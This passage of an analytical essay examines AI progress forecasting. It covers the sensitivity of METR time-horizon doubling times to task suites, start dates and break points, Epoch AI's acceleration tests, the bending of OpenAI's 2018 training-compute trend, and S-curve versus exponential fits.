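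ErnestScribbler tested this reply in a reanalysis published in November 2026 that carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the horizons and the doubling time. Including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by only 14%, although Witkin had argued that the intervals for the human times would be enormous. The 14% does not cover the possibility that METR's testers were all faster or slower than they should have been. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at a 3.6-month doubling time.

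At least one correction raises the horizons. METR counts only successful human attempts, arguing that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But a failed three-hour attempt may still indicate that the task takes longer than three hours. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

Across all these variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. In the forecast from 27 hours to 167, a 10% change in a doubling time of 3.6 months moves the date by about one month. This is good evidence that the trend holds despite the uncertainty in the human times, as ErnestScribbler modelled it.

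### Errors that grow with task length

The reply does not cover errors that are larger on long tasks than on short ones, which is the pattern Witkin expects. Nobody can complete a very short task much faster than the testers did, but a specialist might need far less time for a long one. Correcting the times would then compress the range of task lengths and make the line less steep.

Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months. That is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, and at that rate the horizon reaches 167 hours in another 11 months. Now suppose that the one-hour tasks do take an hour but the 27-hour tasks take only nine. The horizon has then doubled 3.17 times, or once every 6.3 months. Starting from nine hours instead of 27, it needs about 27 more months to reach 167 hours. Correcting the error delays the forecast by 16 months. If all the times had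 been too long by a factor of three, the correction would have delayed it by less than seven months.

ErnestScribbler suggests one possible bias of this kind, which is that METR may have had stronger testers on the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones, and horizons have grown faster than the plot shows. Witkin expects the opposite. The public data are not enough to check this, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed.

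METR's note on limitations offers a partial defence. The tasks in the suite differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest were overestimated by a factor of three and the shortest not at all, and the error grew steadily with task length, the true range would be 11.7 doublings, and the long-run doubling time would be only about 14% longer than METR reports. But the note also includes a warning from METR researcher Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

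Random noise also makes the slope more uncertain over short periods. If 12 models are released at even intervals over T years, each with an independent error of typically one doubling, the standard error of the slope is about 1/T doublings a year. Over six years, a measured doubling time of 207 days (6.8 months) would be uncertain by less than a month either way. Over one year, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months could be anything from 2.8 to 5.1 months within one standard error.

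## How the start date and break points change the slope

The slope depends heavily on which years a forecaster includes. When METR moved from TH1.0 to TH1.1 in early 2026, it fitted lines from three starting dates on both suites. The table gives the doubling times, followed by Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 estimate. The last column shows how long a 27-hour horizon would take to grow by 6.2 doublings to 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year.

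| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time in days (95% interval) | Growth per year | Years from 27 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | TH1.0 | 196 (162–223) | 3.6-fold | 3.3 |
| Since 2019 | TH1.1, with TH1.0 for the oldest models | 197 | 3.6-fold | 3.3 |
| Since 2023 | TH1.0 | 165 (129–211) | 4.6-fold | 2.8 |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 (107–161) | 6.9-fold | 2.2 |
| Since 2024 | TH1.0 | 109 | 10-fold | 1.9 |
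| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 | 17-fold | 1.5 |
| Estimate of November 2026 | Later tasks | about 110 (3.6 months) | 10-fold | 1.9 |

Starting from November 2026, the slowest of these lines reaches a working year in March 2030 and the fastest in May 2028.

METR calculated the intervals by resampling its tasks, so they show how much the doubling time might change if METR had tested the same models on other tasks. They do not account for the choice of years, but they do help to judge whether progress has sped up. On TH1.0, the interval for models since 2023 includes 196 days, so luck in the choice of tasks could have produced the apparent speed-up. On TH1.1, the interval ends at 161 days, well below the long-run figure.

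Changing the task suite from TH1.0 to TH1.1 by itself shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower early points and higher late ones make the line steeper. From the first version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 289 minutes on TH1.0, doubling every 172 days. On TH1.1 it grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes, doubling every 151 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it enlarged the suite without strict selection criteria. It also switched to new testing software, but this made little difference in a comparison on the same tasks.

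The two lines since 2019 agree almost exactly, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because they share their three earliest points. METR kept the TH1.0 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed major changes to run in the new set-up. These three are the only points from before 2023, and points at either end of a series have the most influence on its slope.

### Why a short series is easy to misread

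A later start date leaves fewer points to fit. METR fits its trend to models that set a record when they came out. It had 17 such models on TH1.0 and 11 on TH1.1. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the TH1.1 update, METR had six data points when it first suggested, in 2025, that progress might have sped up in 2024. The list of record-setters also depends on which models METR has time to test. In May 2026, METR's public page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without an estimate.

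With so few points, the slope can change a lot within months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 historically. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than before. He had earlier seen reasonable arguments for a much steeper rise, which might have brought an eight-hour horizon by that August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. But by early 2026, with later models and the new suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for 2024 and 2025 together.

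The points are also not fully independent of one another. Every model attempts the same tasks, so a suite that favours one kind of skill raises the scores of all the models that have it. Successive models from one company share much of their training data and methods, so if one does unusually well on the suite, the next probably will too. A few high points in a row then look like a change in the slope.

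Fitting the line only to record-setting models adds a bias. A model is more likely to count as a record if METR happens to overestimate its horizon, and may be left out if METR underestimates it. If the errors had stayed the same size, this would mostly raise the whole line. But the errors have grown as models approached the longest tasks, so the bias is probably largest for recent models, which would make the slope too steep.

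Choices in the analysis also change the slope. METR's March 2026 review found that most reasonable alternatives to its method lower the 50% horizons of recent models and change those of older models less. For example, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task cuts recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

A 35% error in a model's time horizon, the most that METR attributes to the shape of the success curve, changes the doubling time more when the window is short. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019, and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours seven years later, which gives a doubling time of 177 days. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is 35% lower, the doubling time is 185 days. Starting from GPT-4o, which had a horizon of about five minutes in May 2024, the doubling time is 88 days, or 97 with the same correction. The correction therefore adds about 5% over the long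 window and 10% over the short one, far too little to explain the difference between 88 and 177 days.

### How to test for a break point

A break point is a date at which the slope or level of a trend changes. Allowing one always lets a line fit past data at least as well, because the analyst can choose the date that suits the data best. Suppose an analyst tries ten dates, and each has a 5% chance of producing an impressive break from noise alone. If the ten results were independent, the chance of at least one false break would be about 40%. Neighbouring dates give similar results, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

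One guard against such overfitting is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each number it has to fit. For lines fitted by least squares, it is

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln n

where n is the number of points, k the number of fitted quantities and RSS the sum of the squared distances between points and line. Lower is better. A line with a bend needs two more quantities than a straight line: the date of the bend and the second slope. With 11 points, these add 2 × ln 11, or 4.8, to the criterion, so the bend must reduce RSS by at least 35% to be worthwhile. If the line may also jump at the break, there is a third extra quantity and RSS has to fall by 48%. With 100 points, a reduction of only 9% would justify a bend.

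The formula assumes independent errors, but the errors in METR's data points are not independent. It also penalizes the break date no more than a slope, even though searching many dates gives the model more chances to fit noise. A break that only just passes the test is therefore doubtful.

In a backtest, the analyst fits each curve to the data up to some past date and scores its predictions against what followed. A more flexible curve scores better only if it captures a pattern that continues, and one that bends to follow noise will usually do worse than a straight line. However, analysts who choose which curves to test after seeing the whole series have already used some of the data they are supposed to be predicting.

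### Epoch AI's test of the acceleration

Epoch AI used both methods in April 2026 to test whether progress had sped up. Its four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's TH1.1 horizons, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index for WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

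- a single straight line
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others
- a line with at most one break point, which the BIC could accept or reject
- five smoothly accelerating curves, ranging from a line with a small logarithmic term to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date.

Reasoning models are language models that developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering. The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The first reasoning models came out in late 2024. The two separate lines could differ in both level and slope.

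Epoch AI tested the eight curves with expanding-window validation, which imitates a forecaster who updates after each new model. It fitted the curves to the early data, compared their predictions with the later results, then added one observation to the fitting data and repeated the process. The first window ended in January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI measured the errors at several distances but chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

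It also prepared each dataset in four ways. One used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave every day a value, either by carrying the latest record forward or by drawing a straight line between one record and the next. Daily values prevent frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same for all four.

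Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others, so their doubling time on METR's measure was between a half and a third as long.

The evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than the evidence for this two-line pattern. Epoch AI tested the ranking by removing single observations, or blocks of 10% of the daily data, and checking whether another curve ranked first. On each measure, several of the accelerating curves did about as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. Nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models before late 2024, which leaves about a year and a half of data to test it on. The six-month prediction periods also overlap, so they provide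 fewer independent tests than their number suggests.

One argument for the split is that it follows a known change in how developers built models, rather than whichever date gave the best fit. Epoch AI cautions that the division is imperfect, because developers also expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power per answer during the same months.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, since a single straight line predicted its results best. Models on WeirdML get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But the data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect even if there was one.

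Epoch AI also cautions that the three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately worked on them. Progress on tasks without checkable answers may not have sped up as much. The three measures are therefore evidence about only a limited part of what AI does, and someone forecasting the quality of legal advice, for example, has less reason to use the steeper slope.

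Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, where a small gain in ability raises the horizon a lot. This might account for some of the speed-up in METR's series. Leading models passed through most of the stretch in 2023 and 2024, which could make those years look fast compared with the years before. It does not explain 2025, when the horizon grew from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in nine months, doubling every 113 days.

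### Jumps that look like slopes

Epoch AI found a jump as well as a steeper slope, and the jump matters because a single line fitted across it will be steeper than the underlying trend. Suppose ability rises steadily by one unit a year over two years and also jumps by one unit in the middle. A least-squares line through evenly spaced points has a slope of about 1.75 units a year. Extending that line would overpredict yearly progress by 75%, although the underlying rate never changed. A jump brings all later milestones forward by the same amount of time, while a steeper slope brings distant milestones forward by more than near ones.

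The same problem arises with a second proposed break point, in October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI has sped up the company's research, partly with an internal version of the ECI. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), this index rose about twice as fast in the year from October 2025 as in the year before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), instead gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, and gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up. Both comparison periods fall after the first acceleration, so the second would come on top of it.

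Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. They can see the graph of the index, which dprkay (2026) redrew with different sets of models in *dprkay's Shortform*. One version had a jump at the arrival of Mythos, a larger family of Anthropic models, then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. It matched the points quite well. dprkay acknowledges that METR argues against a jump alone in its report, but a jump combined with a smaller change of slope remains possible.

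The difference matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed this threshold, but a slope 1.63 times the earlier one would not reach it.

METR's public time horizons do not show a similar second acceleration. The doubling time of 3.6 months from November 2026 is about the same as the TH1.0 figure for models since 2024 and longer than the TH1.1 figure. This is only weak evidence against a break at Anthropic, because METR had changed its tasks by then and companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

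### Choosing between the recent window and the long one

Extending a trend line past a break point produces a wrong forecast, which in this case was too low. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, the original doubling time of 207 days gives a horizon of about 13 hours in November 2026, less than half the 27 hours METR reported.

The steepest line instead overshot the measured 27 hours. With its doubling time of 89 days, and starting from the 293 minutes that METR eventually settled on for Opus 4.5, it gives about 82 hours a year later. The TH1.1 line for models since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days, comes closest at 33 hours. This comparison is rough because METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and its previous change of task suite had moved one model's horizon by a factor of 2.4. Still, it is a reason to distrust lines fitted to the shortest window as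 well as the longest.

The argument for using the recent window is that its points come from models built roughly as developers build them now. The data from 2019 to 2022 cover three models that METR never ran on TH1.1 and that were built before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. *METR Time Horizons* points out that the ECI also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, which makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks caused the change. The essay still predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing spending and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. METR's November 2026 estimate shows that the fast pace had not ended by then.

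The case for a longer window is that the recent fast growth may come from a method that companies can expand quickly only once. If so, a line fitted to those years extends a temporary spurt as if it were permanent. A longer window averages over fast and slow periods, and the years covered by a long-range forecast will probably include both. The recent line also has less than three years of history, so it has had little opportunity to fail.

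Some commenters under the essay saw signs of slowing in the 80% horizons. One described a near-standstill after GPT-4, then rapid growth as companies expanded reinforcement learning, then a return to the earlier slope after o3. Another noted that Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon had caused excitement, had an 80% horizon on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2.

Much of this difference may come from the few failures on very short tasks that raise a strong model's 50% horizon and lower its 80% horizon. When METR removed those failures from Opus 4.6's record, the ratio between the two horizons fell from about ten to about four, which is normal for earlier models. The 80% horizons are therefore a reason to think the 50% line was somewhat too steep in early 2026, but they are not good evidence that progress had returned to its old rate.

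A forecaster who favours the long window should still start from the present horizon rather than the old line. By the essay's calculation, two years of doubling every 3.5 months leave the horizon about ten times longer than two years of doubling every seven months would have. That lead equals about two years of growth at the slower rate, and models keep it even if growth slows again.

A forecast can also use more than one slope. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months for one more year and then returns to the long-run rate, it grows from 27 hours to 2,000 (a working year) in about two and a half years, by mid-2029. The recent line alone gives 1.9 years, and the long-run line gives 3.3. The choice of slope hardly matters for nearby targets. The two lines give dates about three months apart for a 54-hour horizon, but almost a year and a half apart for a 2,000-hour one.

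## The training-compute line and how it bent

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Had it doubled every two years, roughly as the number of transistors on a chip does under Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold. Enough time has passed to compare the 3.4-month doubling time with the compute developers went on to use.

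### Two systems at the ends of the line

The line starts with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning popular in 2012, which took five to six days to train on two graphics cards. It ends with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017. OpenAI's chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shows about 15 systems. Where possible, OpenAI's researchers counted the arithmetic operations in a system's training. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed rate of use, typically a third. For AlexNet the two methods agreed closely, at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations.

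OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. Compute had doubled about 18 times since AlexNet, in just over 60 months, or once every 3.3 months, so the two end points alone nearly reproduce the published slope. If the series had ended a year earlier with Neural Architecture Search, a Google system from November 2016, the same calculation would have given a doubling time of about four months.

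The end point also depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/250 of OpenAI's estimate. AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games against itself, and playing those games took far more computation than adjusting the network, so the gap may exist because Epoch AI's figure leaves out the games. With that figure, the doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero is 5.8 months.

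Even so, the largest training runs grew very quickly until 2016. Google's translation system of September 2016 would then hold the record, and the doubling time from AlexNet to that system is about 3.5 months. But this rate depends on only a few uncertain points. OpenAI's estimate for the translation system, for example, includes a factor of about 32 for its larger training data, which is the midpoint between 10 and 100 on a logarithmic scale.

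OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers paying to use more chips at once. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually end the trend, but thought it could continue for several more years. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a US congressional committee in 2018 that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years.

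### How long anyone could pay for it

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, tested that expectation against budgets. Carey used the 3.5-month doubling time from OpenAI's original version, at which compute grows about tenfold a year. The price of computation was falling much more slowly, by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

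Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Carey assumed a private company could spend at most $20 billion, about the annual research and development budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government willing to spend 1% of US GDP, as the United States did on the Manhattan Project, could pay $200 billion, enough to sustain the trend for five to six years. Even if specialised chips made computation another thousand times cheaper, the trend could continue for only about ten years in all. (An arithmetic error makes the private and government limits up to half a year too late, but this does not affect the argument.) Brockman's five years would have taken the trend past what any company could afford.

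AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* objected instead to the inference many readers had drawn from OpenAI's finding, that very capable systems would arrive sooner. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, each unit of it had also produced less progress than they had assumed.

By 2021 the largest training runs had fallen below the line. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. To stay on the line, a developer would have had to spend $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion on a run about 100 times larger than the one that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

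Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, calculated what the trend would cost at Google's cloud rates. A model on the trend line would cost over $450 million to train by the end of 2021. If prices stayed constant, one training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, more than a year of the Apollo programme at its peak by October 2024, and more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. If the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, the GDP date would move only to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, only to May 2027.

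Chips would run out even sooner than money. CSET's *AI and Compute* estimated that by December 2025, training a single model on the trend would occupy every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. Having ten times as many chips would delay that point by only a year.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend in training compute would break within two to three years, if it had not already. They noted that GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute their trend line predicted. Elsewhere they wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, but their figure of 600,000-fold growth since AlexNet works out to one doubling every 4.8 months. They expected compute growth to slow rather than stop, and progress to depend much more on better algorithms.

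### A larger dataset and a slower line

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled every 5.6 months (95% interval 5.0 to 6.2). The paper also identifies a separate group of very large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, that used roughly 100 or more times as much compute as systems on the main trend. Compute in this group doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

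Their data also help to explain OpenAI's slope. For the 31 systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, training compute doubled every 3.7 months, nearly the same rate as OpenAI found with a smaller sample from the same years. For the 62 systems after that, it doubled every 4.5 months. Yet over the whole period from AlexNet to early 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months, more slowly than in either part, because the second fitted line starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, well below the end of the first at about 10²¹. A few unusually large training runs near the end of OpenAI's window had pulled up the end of its line.

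Sevilla and colleagues thought it more likely that OpenAI had mixed two trends than that a single trend had slowed. They pointed to companies' sudden willingness to spend far more on some projects. But they had picked out the large models by eye and then chosen a statistical threshold to match, and they said they were not confident in the distinction. They also warned against fitting lines to record-setting training runs, because a few outliers can easily dominate the fit.

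### What the difference in slope amounts to

If training compute doubles every 3.4 months, it doubles 28.2 times in eight years and grows about 300-million-fold. If it doubles every six months, it doubles 16 times and grows about 65,000-fold. The two forecasts differ by a factor of about three after one year and almost 5,000 after eight.

The table extends both slopes from AlexNet and compares them with Epoch AI's estimates for three later models, each the largest known training run when it came out. Grok 4 is a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

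| Model | Estimated operations | Line doubling every 3.4 months | Line doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 210 times too high | 16 times too low |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2,900 times too high | 23 times too low |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 35,000 times too high | 22 times too low |

The error of the 3.4-month line keeps growing. The six-month line is too low by roughly the same factor each time, so its slope is nearly right. The largest runs had moved well above it by 2020 and have grown at about the same rate as the line since then.

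A forecaster who overcorrected for the slowdown would have predicted too little growth. Training compute grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or one doubling every 5.8 months. Sevilla and colleagues summarise Lyzhov's result as a doubling time of more than two years, which would have given at most sixfold growth over the same period. Their own trend for very large models, a doubling every ten months, gives a training run about 35 times smaller than Grok 4's when extended from early 2022 to July 2025. They had cautioned that the apparent slowdown in this group might be noise, since it rested on fewer than 20 models, and had suggested the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 as one possible temporary cause.

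### How compute kept growing within the budgets

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth means doubling every 5.2 months. The largest known run it lists is still Grok 4, from mid-2025. At fivefold growth, a run about ten times larger should have taken place by December 2026. The trend estimate is therefore better supported up to mid-2025 than for the period since.

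Higher spending accounts for most of this growth. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that the performance per dollar of AI chips rises 1.49-fold. Together these give 5.2-fold growth, close to the observed rate. Carey had expected costs to rise much faster, because a 3.4- or 3.5-month doubling time required it. In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, the cost of a final training run rose about tenfold every two years between 2009 and 2022.

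With slower growth, training costs still reach the ceilings, but later. On Lohn and Musser's line, the cost of a training run rises from $450 million at the end of 2021 to the size of the US economy in about four and a half years. If costs rise 3.5-fold a year, the same increase takes almost nine years.

Budgets also turned out to be less fixed than Carey assumed. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The 2026 figure, annualized, is about twice Carey's limit for a private company, but it covers all of Anthropic's computing, while Carey's limit applied to a single experiment.

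Training time is also limited. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because starting later with better hardware and methods would work better. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, yearly growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, though developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

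### Chip sales are a separate line

Growth in the supply of AI chips has slowed. In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but this slowing is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the next generation of chips.

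This figure covers new chips for every purpose, including running finished models for users, so it doesn't measure growth in training compute, which refers to a single model. The compute of the largest training run can grow faster than chip sales if the run lasts longer or uses a larger share of the world's chips. The biggest developers have been increasing their share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

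A developer's share of chip sales cannot exceed 100%, so those sales eventually limit training runs as well. Suppose the largest run used computing power equal to a tenth of a quarter's chip sales. If the computing power it needed grew 3.6-fold a year (fivefold growth, excluding the effect of longer runs) and sales grew 2.5-fold, it would need a whole quarter's output after a little over six years. The largest runs could therefore keep growing fast for several more years despite the slowdown in chip sales, but the slowdown makes that growth harder to sustain.

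OpenAI's slope was too steep, and the critics' cost calculations gave good reason to reject it years before the training runs it predicted failed to appear. Yet compute continued to grow exponentially, doubling 30 times in the 153 months from AlexNet to Grok 4, or once every 5.1 months. The cost calculations put an upper limit on the growth rate that could be sustained, but gave no way to predict how fast compute would grow below that limit. The trend in Sevilla and colleagues' full dataset since 2010 was a much better guide to that rate than either OpenAI's steep line to 2018 or the near-standstill that followed.

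## Which curve the data support: exponential, S-curve or faster than exponential

Capability could follow a different curve even while training compute stays close to a log-linear trend. Many sceptics expect an S-curve, in which growth starts out exponential and then levels off. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, gives substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. These curves can look the same for years and still lead to very different forecasts.

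### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

The usual S-curve is the logistic function of time:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and t₀ the inflection point, where the curve has reached half its ceiling. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so dropping the 1 changes almost nothing:

h(t) ≈ K·e^(−r·t₀)·e^(rt)

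This is ordinary exponential growth, and its logarithm is a straight line with slope r and intercept ln K − r·t₀. Early data can therefore determine r and the intercept, but not the ceiling K and the inflection point t₀ separately. If the ceiling is ten times higher and the inflection point comes (ln 10)/r later, the early part of the curve stays the same.

The table shows, in hours, an exponential and two S-curves that match its early growth. The exponential grows tenfold a year, which is close to METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

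| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 200 | S-curve with a ceiling of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 67 | 95 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 167 | 667 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 196 | 1,667 |

After two years the S-curves differ by less than 5%, although one has a ceiling ten times higher than the other. Their inflection points are a year apart.

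An S-curve falls below its exponential by exactly the fraction h/K, its current value divided by its ceiling. A curve at 5% of its ceiling is therefore 5% below the exponential. At the inflection point, which is half the ceiling, it is 50% below, still only about one of METR's usual error bars from the straight line. Data from several models would show the bend sooner than data from one, but the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate r from the same noisy points, and a slightly lower r can look much like the start of a bend.

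METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons. The better one is that small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes" when only the left side of the curve is available. METR also says the fit is poor because growth has shown no sign of slowing. This is too strong, since a logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits any exponential series as well as an exponential curve does.

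Early data rule out low ceilings. They can also be tested against a logistic curve, whose growth rate is r(1 − h/K), where h is the time horizon and K is its ceiling. This rate can only fall as h rises, so the doubling time gets longer from the start, imperceptibly at first, and is twice its original length at the inflection point. METR's measured doubling times have instead shortened, from about seven months over the whole period since 2019 to between three and four months for recent models. A single logistic curve in hours cannot reproduce that speed-up, wherever its ceiling is.

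### A fitted ceiling of three to four hours

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for the 15 models that had set records, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025. They concluded that the curve's inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

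They wrote that their aim was to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own". They called continued exponential improvement plausible and said that data alone could not rule out either curve. A later version, presented as a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, has the firmer title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract repeats both the disclaimer about forecasting and the claim that the inflection point has passed.

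The large difference in squared error arises mostly because Ge and colleagues squared the misses in minutes, so a few models with long horizons outweigh all the others. Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of one minute instead of the measured 5.4. That is wrong by a factor of more than five, but it adds only 19 to the sum of squares. Missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 10% adds 188. METR squares the misses in logarithms when it fits its line, and on that scale the GPT-4 error counts about 300 times as much as the GPT-5 error.

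The scale also affects how well the early part of the S-curve appears to fit. A curve with the published inflection date and a ceiling of 200 minutes that passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes would give GPT-4 about 11 seconds and GPT-2 less than a thousandth of a second, when METR measured two seconds for GPT-2. These misses would be enormous on a logarithmic plot but would add very little to a squared error measured in minutes.

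A single large miss could account for the exponential's mean squared error of 340, so the figure doesn't mean that the curve failed across the board. Over 15 models, the squared errors total about 5,100, which is roughly the square of 71 minutes. For a model like GPT-5, missing by 71 minutes is an error of roughly a factor of two, which is within METR's usual error bar. Some of the error probably arose because the exponential grew too slowly, since METR's original line already passed below o3, the newest model it covered.

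Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because they fitted their curve to minimise the same error they then scored it on, whereas METR fitted its line on a logarithmic scale. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two, and they tested both on the data used to fit them. The difference in scale probably explains why METR, in an appendix to its paper, had found an inflection point far in the future. A logarithmic fit gives every model equal weight, so the speed-up since 2024 pulls the fitted ceiling upwards.

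The paper does not state the ceiling, but it can be estimated from the inflection date, 6 June 2025, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. o3 came out seven weeks before that date and Grok 4 five weeks after. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's estimates that summer as 92 minutes for o3 and 110 for Grok 4, though METR's paper gives 110 for o3 as well. If the curve was between 92 and 110 minutes on the inflection date, its ceiling is between 184 and 220 minutes, or about 3.1 to 3.7 hours.

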